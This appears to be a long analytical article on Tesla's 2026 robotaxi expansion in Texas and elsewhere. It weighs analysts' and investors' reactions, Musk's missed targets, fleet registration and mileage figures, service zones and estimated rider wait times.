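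Other people dismissed the launches from the start. Ross Gerber, a fund manager, called them a distraction, according to the headline of the Benzinga article. Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘Robotaxi’ expansion looks like another stock pump before earnings* (2026) argued that Tesla had for the third time announced a driverless milestone days before an earnings call. It cited the first unsupervised rides in January and a single car that drove itself to its buyer in June 2025. The June example is weak because the next earnings call was weeks away. A later item on the same page as Teslarati's *Tesla gets bold Robotaxi prediction from Wall Street firm* took the opposite view, arguing that Tesla had expanded so deliberately that it was hard to believe it would open a city before it was ready.

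If Tesla meant to lift its share price, it failed. The shares had gained 4% on the day of the January announcement, their best day in two months. On Monday, April 20, the first trading day after the Dallas and Houston launches, they fell more than 2%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost only 0.4%. They fell nearly 2% more on Tuesday. Invezz's *Tesla stock slips 2% on Monday after last week's rally* (2026) notes that they had risen nearly 15% the week before. But that rally ended before Tesla announced the launches, and came when hopes for an end to the Iran conflict were lifting the whole market.

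Investors may have valued the launches even though the shares fell. Tesla had said in January that it would launch in both cities, so the share price may already have reflected those plans, and many people were nervous about the results due on Wednesday. Still, any momentum that investors saw that week did not show up in the price.

### A company valued on its future fleet

Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion when Reuters published its report on the test rides, more than five times as much as any other carmaker. Reuters attributed much of that value to investors' conviction that Tesla would soon have a vast fleet of robotaxis.

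Morgan Stanley attributed only $45 of its $415 price target for Tesla, or 11%, to the company's existing business of making and selling electric cars, according to Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley says Tesla stock upside looks limited after earnings* (2026). Most of the rest came from software, robotaxis, energy and Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing. The bank published a best case of $826 a share if all of these succeed and a worst case of $131 if Tesla remains dependent on cars. Robotaxis account for only part of that difference, but they were the part the public could already try.

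The robotaxis' current income hardly mattered. If the 42 Teslas on the Texas register in May had each driven 100 miles a day with a passenger paying $2 a mile, they would have brought in about $3 million a year. Tesla as a whole took in that much in less than 20 minutes in the first quarter, when its revenue was $22.39 billion. Shareholders cared about a launch with one car because it might help them judge the prospects of a fleet of a million.

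### The targets Tesla set

Musk had encouraged these expectations with a series of targets. In July 2025, a month after the Austin launch, he said the service would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate". The results in the table come from Reuters and from Insurance Journal, which reprinted a June 2026 Bloomberg article.

| Date of target | Target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin, plus the Bay Area with human drivers |
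| October 2025 | At least 500 cars in the Austin area | End of 2025 | About 50 in May 2026 |
| January 2026 | Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas | End of June 2026 | Two or three on time, five by July 21 |
| April 2026 | "A dozen or so states" | End of 2026 | Two states by late July |

Musk also pushed back his financial forecasts. In April 2025 he said robotaxis would make a material difference to Tesla's profits by mid-2026, and that millions of Teslas would be driving themselves in the second half of that year. On the April 2026 call he said the robotaxi business would "not be super material this year" but probably would be in 2027.

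The later targets were also easier to meet with a small fleet. Tesla could not have served half the country, or put 500 cars in Austin, without building a large service. But it could open in seven metropolitan areas with seven cars, or in a dozen states with a dozen, and Dallas and Houston had started with one each. The number of cities tripled on April 18, which would have looked like a tripling of the service to a shareholder who followed only that number, even though riders in Austin would have noticed no difference.

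### Doubts before the test rides

Much of Wall Street had concluded that the rollout was slow before Reuters published its findings. On April 21, the day before Tesla's results, the investment bank Jefferies wrote that covering 25% to 50% of potential US markets in 2026 looked "beyond reach".

More criticism followed the April 22 call, in which Musk offered no new details about Dallas and Houston. The investment bank William Blair described the call as "low energy" and the rollout as "far slower than expected", Reuters reported the next day. Barclays noted that Tesla had only a "nominal number of driverless vehicles". Morgan Stanley, whose analyst had praised the launches on Sunday, wrote that robotaxis were "progressing slower than investor expectations", which limited how far the shares could rise in the near term.

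Percoco's two verdicts are compatible because opening two cities without monitors was more than Tesla had done before but less than investors had been waiting for. The Miami Herald article on the bank's valuation also reports that robotaxi mileage had grown more than 2.5 times since December. It is unclear from the article whether this was a weekly rate or a running total, which would keep rising even if Tesla added no cars.

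The table shows how widely opinions of the company differed that week. Tesla's shares closed at about $387 on April 22.

| Firm | Rating | Price target | View of the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wedbush | Outperform | $600 | "The path is here" |
| Bank of America | Buy | $460 | A positive catalyst |
| Morgan Stanley | Neutral | $415 | Progress, but slower than investors expected |
| Barclays | Neutral | $360 | Needs clearer proof that Tesla can add cars |
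| Jefferies | Hold | $350 | Target for 2026 "beyond reach" |
| Wells Fargo | Underweight | $125 | Progressing, but little revenue before 2027 |

The figures for Wedbush, Barclays and Wells Fargo come from *Dan Ives Says Tesla Is ‘Morphing Into A Physical AI Stalwart’* (Paul, 2026). Of the six firms, only Jefferies is known to have raised its target that week, from $300, citing better medium-term growth prospects. The launches seem to have changed few minds. People who believed in Tesla's plan counted them as support for it, while doubters pointed to the number of cars.

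Garrett Nelson of CFRA told Reuters that shareholders would forgive Musk for missing his targets as long as Tesla showed in a few markets that the business was "scalable", because they were used to things happening "on Elon time". In June, when the state register listed 59 Teslas, he called the figure "well short of even our very bearish outlook".

Tesla's shares fell 3.5% on April 23. Motley Fool's *Why Tesla Stock Sank Today* (2026) attributed the drop to Tesla's spending plans and a bad day for technology companies, and did not mention robotaxis in its summary. Reuters put Tesla's market value at $1.5 trillion that day and $1.6 trillion on May 12, so the doubts caused no lasting fall in its value in the weeks before Reuters published its test rides.

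The contrast at the start of the Reuters article is a little too sharp. There were optimists, but the usual view among analysts in late April was that Tesla was behind schedule, as Reuters mentioned further down. The analysts had complained about the number of cars and the timetable, and the reporters showed how those problems affected someone trying to get to City Hall.

### The fall in July

Investors reacted more harshly after the next earnings call. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CTV News, that Tesla's shares were down 13% on the afternoon of July 23, on course for their biggest one-day loss in more than a year. They last traded at $319.69, down 14.5%, and more than 114 million shares changed hands, twice the usual number, according to Edgeman (2026) in *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Down 14.5% on Disappointing Earnings*.

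Reuters thought the robotaxi update had "likely contributed". Barclays wrote that Tesla had given no new targets for expansion and "hasn't met previously laid out targets". The day before the call, after several analysts had commented on the slow expansion, Tesla announced that it was in Tampa and Orlando. This announcement fits Electrek's pattern better than the June 2025 delivery does, and it did not help the shares either. The new zones were in quieter areas outside the city centers, as in Houston and Miami.

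Tesla had other bad news besides robotaxis. Edgeman blamed earnings that were weaker than investors had expected. *Tesla mit weniger Gewinn und höheren Kosten* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, put lower profit and higher costs in its headline, although it began with Tesla's slow progress toward robots and self-driving taxis. Tesla released all of this within a few hours, so nobody can tell from the share price how much each item contributed.

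The long waits got little attention in Reuters' July article. It mentioned the test rides at the end, but the analysts it quoted talked about targets, the number of cars and the distance driven. Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester compared Tesla's 380,000 miles without a monitor with Waymo's more than 220 million, nearly 600 times as many.

### Driving without a monitor and running a service

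People who argued about the April launches were often discussing two different claims. One was that Tesla's cars could drive in a new city from the first day without an employee on board. The other was that Tesla had a usable, growing service there. A single car that drove perfectly would support the first claim, but it couldn't serve most riders in Dallas. A service can also be usable without driverless cars, as Uber's is.

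Percoco used "material evolution" to describe driving without monitors, and the test rides provide little evidence against that claim. The reporters completed at least three rides in Dallas and one in Houston, and Reuters mentions no crash or near miss on any of them. These rides are also very weak evidence of safety, because even if half of all rides ended in a crash, there would be a 6% chance of completing four without one.

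The rides do show how much help the cars had. Tesla had closed part of downtown to the cars and kept them off the freeway, and one car missed the same left turn four times before the passenger spoke to a remote attendant. The cars could drive without an employee on board, but only on roads Tesla allowed and with staff available by voice link. Musk's claim that the technology "works anywhere" did not describe the Dallas service in May. Tesla could reply that the software could handle downtown and that the company had closed the area as a precaution.

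The test rides gave much less support to the claim that the service was usable. The reporter in Dallas searched for 36 minutes before the app offered him a car, the one in Houston lost a car she had booked, and the one in Austin found no cars available on more than a quarter of his checks. Perry's remark about "monetizing" depends on this claim, because a company can't earn money from riders it can't serve.

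The test rides are less useful for judging whether the service was growing, because Reuters measured waits only once, over a few weeks, and a single measurement can't show a trend. There is little other evidence from Dallas and Houston. Electrek reported that in the first 24 hours the app had a car available 0% to 2% of the time, except for a short period in the morning when availability reached about 50%. Robotaxi Tracker's count then rose from one car to three in each city by the end of April, a 200% increase that amounts to two more cars per city.

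### Judging an early service by its direction

Investors who still believed in Tesla could reasonably reply to the Reuters article that a new service with a handful of cars will always have long waits, and should be judged on whether it is improving and how fast it can grow. Munster made a version of this argument after the July call, in Benzinga's *Tesla Could 'Eventually Drop a Bomb on Waymo,' Gene Munster Says* (2026). He summed up Tesla's approach as "Keep it safe, learn" and thought the company expected to overwhelm Waymo later. He was responding to Elluswamy, who had said the time needed to open a new city would shrink toward zero and that Tesla would eventually open whole states at once.

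The argument is strongest on cost and production. Waits in Dallas were long mainly because there were so few cars, and Tesla can build cars very quickly. 许's *关于Robotaxi规模化部署和Optimus机器人上市节奏，这是摩根大通特斯拉工厂的最新调研* reported that JPMorgan analysts who visited Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, heard that the company was limiting the number of Model Ys it added because it expected to have Cybercabs soon. Tesla put the cost of running a Model Y or Model 3 as a robotaxi at 50 to 60 cents a mile, while existing ride-hailing services charged about $2.50 to $3. If those figures are right, Tesla would have a strong reason to add cars once it trusted them.

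Elluswamy used mileage to argue for judging the service by its direction. He said on the July call that growth was "literally exponential" but still in its early part, which made it hard for others to understand. The arithmetic partly supports him. Tesla's total of unsupervised miles was growing by about 17% a week that summer, doubling every four and a half weeks. If that rate held, 380,000 miles would become 220 million in about 40 weeks.

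However, no company can keep up such growth without more cars, because there is a limit to how far each car can drive in a day. In July Tesla reportedly had only about 30 unsupervised cars, fewer than before, so the extra miles must have come largely from driving each car more.

The number of unsupervised cars was therefore the best single measure of whether the service was progressing, because it directly affects wait times and Tesla had said it would add cars only as it became confident in them. In May, Electrek and Robotaxi Tracker could find only 20 to 25 such cars. That was little evidence of momentum, so people who saw momentum in April were relying on a forecast.

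In December 2025, Percoco predicted that Tesla would have about 1,000 robotaxis in 2026 and a million by 2035. Yahoo Finance's *Tesla Stock In Focus* put the fleet at 50 to 150 cars at the time. Morgan Stanley repeated the prediction in January and added a forecast of about 30,000 cars by the end of the decade. Percoco also told investors to watch for three developments, none of them about wait times: rides for the public without a monitor, better safety figures without one, and the start of Cybercab production, which Tesla had planned for April.

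Tesla had begun the rides in January, and Musk announced on April 22 that Cybercab production had started. But in May Tesla had 42 cars on the Texas register and needed to multiply that fleet by 24 in less than eight months to reach the forecast 1,000. Including the roughly 156 cars with human drivers in the Bay Area would have brought the total to about 200, a fifth of the forecast.

JPMorgan expected growth to speed up only around the end of 2026, after Tesla released version 15 of its driving software. Tesla still had only a few dozen cars in Texas in June, so Percoco's forecast depended on how many more Tesla added in the second half of the year.

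## Did the service improve as Tesla added cars?

Tesla added far more cars in the second half of 2026 than in the first year of the service. If riders had waited mainly because the fleet was small, waits should have fallen sharply by the autumn, at least in Austin. Good public figures exist for Tesla's cars, service areas and miles in those months, but hardly any exist for waits, so this explanation can mostly be tested only indirectly.

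### From 59 cars to more than 1,500

The Texas register listed 59 Teslas on June 9. On September 3, Tesla sent out dozens of Cybercabs in Austin, according to ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service* (2026). The next day, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* gave the register's total as 420. The November figures below come from two 2026 articles by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* and *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录*.

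| Date (2026) | Registered Teslas | Cybercabs among them | Registered Waymos |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | 59 | not given | more than 600 |
| Early September | 420 | 45 | not given |
| November 17, morning | 1,306 | 573 | 1,321 |
| November 17, evening | 1,507 | 773 | 1,321 |
| November 26 | about 1,840 | 1,107 | not given |

The last total is an estimate that assumes Tesla still had 734 Model Ys on the register, as on November 17.

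Tesla registers its cars in batches, so whether it led Waymo depended on the day. Tesla first moved ahead on November 10 but soon fell behind again. It had added no Cybercabs since the end of October, then added 200 on the afternoon of November 17, which put it back in front. It added another 285 on Thanksgiving Day.

Model Ys as well as Cybercabs contributed to the growth. The number of registered Model Ys nearly doubled, from 375 in early September to 734 in mid-November, although JPMorgan's analysts had heard that Tesla was holding back Model Ys because it expected the Cybercab soon.

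Andrew Percoco's forecast of about 1,000 robotaxis in 2026 looked unlikely in May, but it came true. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Robotaxi Tracker counted more than 1,300 Teslas in all cities on December 2. The total may include the Bay Area cars with human drivers, but subtracting the 156 that Tesla had there last winter would still leave more than 1,100.

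### How many of the cars were working?

A registered car may not be carrying riders yet, and the register doesn't show where it will operate. In mid-November, when the public could ride in Cybercabs only in Austin, a video showed more than 50 of them in a Dallas parking lot and more on a truck nearby. Tesla also maintains its own entries in the register, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026).

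Riders' sightings provide a check on the registration count. Robotaxi Tracker's *Live Fleet Data and Wait Times* explains that a volunteer photographs a car and records its license plate, and the site's administrators check the plate's format and look for duplicates. By late November, riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 registered Cybercabs, or 47%.

Many of the Cybercabs without a sighting were too new for anyone to have seen them, so this doesn't mean that half the fleet was parked. The 518 equal 63% of the 822 Cybercabs registered before Thanksgiving and 90% of the 573 registered by the end of October, so nearly all the older cars may have been on the road. Sightings can also undercount or overcount the working cars, because some may run every day without being photographed and others may have been in a repair shop since a rider saw them in September.

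By August, sightings suggested that Tesla had removed the employee monitors from its Austin Model Ys, IT之家 reported, citing The Verge. In October, Tesla said it had more than 300 Cybercabs operating in Austin. It did not need employees to ride in those either.

Mileage is a better check on the number of working cars than the register or the sightings, because parked cars don't add to it. Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending October 18, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo averaged 406,000 miles a week there from April to June and had more than 250 cars in the city in May, so its cars averaged at most about 230 miles a day each. At that rate, Tesla would have needed about 270 cars to drive its 438,000 miles. Tesla had about 50 in the spring, so its number of working cars in Austin had probably grown at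 least fivefold.

The register may soon be a less accurate guide to the service. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software. Deliveries are due to start in December in the five Texas cities where Tesla has robotaxis. Musk has said owners may be able to add their cars to the robotaxi network that month. These cars would carry other riders only when their owners allowed it.

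### Austin and everywhere else

When a chart of Tesla's and Waymo's Austin mileage appeared on X, Musk commented that it "was never a real contest". The chart compared Tesla's best week so far with Waymo's average from the spring, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends. Waymo had probably grown since then. It had 577 cars registered in Texas in May and 1,321 in November, although many of the new ones may have gone to other cities.

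Across the country, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the spring, seven times Tesla's 558,000 in its best week. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area than Tesla did in all its cities together. Those totals matter for judging the two companies, but the local figures are the relevant ones for someone who needs a ride in Austin. They show a big change from May, when Waymo had about five times as many cars in the city as Tesla.

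They also show how much of Tesla's growth was in Austin. If Austin's 438,000 miles and the total of 558,000 are from the same week, as they seem to be, Austin had 78% of Tesla's unsupervised driving and the other cities shared 120,000 miles. Dallas came second, with 608,130 miles driven without a monitor up to October 18, or about 23,000 a week since the launch in April.

Tesla's mileage kept rising, but it is unclear by how much. On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted that the company had not made clear whether this included supervised driving. The unsupervised total on October 18 was 3.1 million. To reach 10 million by December 2 without counting supervised miles, Tesla would have had to increase its weekly mileage by about 18% every week, nearly tripling it in a month and a half. That is possible, since it is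 close to the summer's growth rate and the Austin mileage had risen 30% in the week before October 18. If the 10 million includes supervised miles, Tesla's unsupervised mileage grew more slowly.

Miles are also an imperfect measure of how many people a service carries, because a car adds to the total when it drives empty to a pickup or takes an indirect route. Lambert reported that a Cybercab spent 70 minutes on a 10-minute trip in September. The detour added miles but made the ride worse for the passenger.

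### Larger zones and longer hours

On August 29, Musk reposted a map comparison showing that the new service area in Dallas was 158% larger than the old one, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's Dallas Robotaxi Zone Is Now 158% Larger Than Before* (2026). If the old zone had not changed since April, the new one covered between 62 and 80 square miles.

A larger zone lets people reach more places but spreads the cars more thinly. Tesla had three cars in Dallas at the end of April and would have needed about eight in the larger zone to keep the same number per square mile. It had more than that. If each car drove as far per day as Waymo's did in Austin, the Dallas mileage corresponds to an average of about 14 cars from April to October, and presumably more by the end.

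Service hours also improved. At 9:30 p.m. one night in August, the app warned Chris Ramos that his trip in Dallas would exceed the car's remaining service time. From November 11, Tesla ran its Model Ys there 24 hours a day without a monitor. On November 19, Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Cybercabs were joining them. A Cybercab has only two seats, so a family of four still has to wait for a Model Y. By Thanksgiving, about 60% of the Teslas on the register were Cybercabs.

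By November 19 Tesla had also added Fort Worth and San Antonio to the six cities it served in Texas and Florida at the start of September. Apart from California, where the cars have human drivers, it still operated in only two states. Musk had predicted "a dozen or so" states by the end of the year. On December 2 Tesla was extending its Austin zone to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, and it planned to start Cybercab rides in Miami on December 10.

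The change in Houston is harder to judge. In April the service had two cars in a small suburban zone. In October Tesla drew a much larger, rocket-shaped zone, with 34 cars to cover it, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*. The new zone included places downtown.

Two days later, some of these places turned out to be only on the map. Ethan McKanna, the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, said Tesla would not serve them (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*). The app also quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip, much longer than it takes to walk, whether that meant the wait or the ride. McKanna's summer internship with Tesla does not seem to have made him reluctant to criticize the service.

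Reuters had found the same problem with City Hall in Dallas. Adding cars does not help with this. Tesla had more than ten times as many cars in Houston as in April, but riders still could not get to those places downtown.

### Waits since the summer

No news organization, researcher or tracker is known to have repeated the Austin log since the fleet grew. Robotaxi Tracker could have repeated it automatically until Tesla blocked its data collection. No other systematic count of Tesla's wait times or availability after June 2026 is known.

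The evidence is anecdotal and mostly about rides that went wrong. In November, Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* reported that the British broadcaster had booked two robotaxis in Texas for a newspaper column. The first, a Cybercab, stopped around the corner from his pickup point and stayed there while its onboard assistant said it was moving. A Tesla representative told him to cancel and request another car. Bloomberg's reporter had a similar problem in June, when a car would not start. These two cases show that cars still failed to move after the fleet grew, but not how often this happened.

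The October mileage gives a better idea of what probably happened to waits in Austin. At an average of 20 mph, driving 438,000 miles in a week takes about 21,900 hours, so around 130 cars were moving on average. At 15 mph, the number is about 174. Tesla had more than 300 Cybercabs there, besides its Model Ys, so well over 100 cars were standing still on average.

Many of those cars were charging, waiting for a cleaning or out of order. But if only 25 were ready to take a rider, the distance formula used earlier for the spring fleet gives an average drive to the pickup of about six minutes in a zone of 245 square miles. With 40 ready, the average drive would be about five minutes. The Reuters log from April is consistent with about four idle cars and a typical drive of 15 minutes, so the typical wait in Austin had probably fallen by more than half.

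This estimate is an average over the whole week, day and night. Waits would be longer at rush hour, when more cars are busy and traffic is slower. The larger service may also have attracted new riders, who use some of the added cars. But demand would have had to grow as fast as the fleet to keep the number of idle cars at four, and then far more of the cars would have been moving.

It is less certain that the app stopped running out of cars, because fleet size did not fully explain the gaps in Austin in April. The larger fleet will have helped a great deal if the main cause was too much demand for the working cars. But if the gaps occurred because Tesla sometimes stopped the whole service, for example in the rain, hundreds of additional cars would have stopped along with the first 50.

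Erlang's formula gives a clearer prediction for Houston. With three cars that are each busy half the time, the app would refuse 13% of requests. With 34 cars and the same amount of work for each, it would refuse about one request in 10,000. If a rider found no car for half an hour in October, as the Reuters reporter did in the spring, the cause would probably be that most of the 34 cars were off the road or that far more people wanted rides than the fleet could carry, rather than chance.

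Anyone with the app could test these estimates in a couple of weeks. If the service still had no car available on 27% of attempts in Austin, a person who tried once on each of ten days would have about a 4% chance of finding a car every time.
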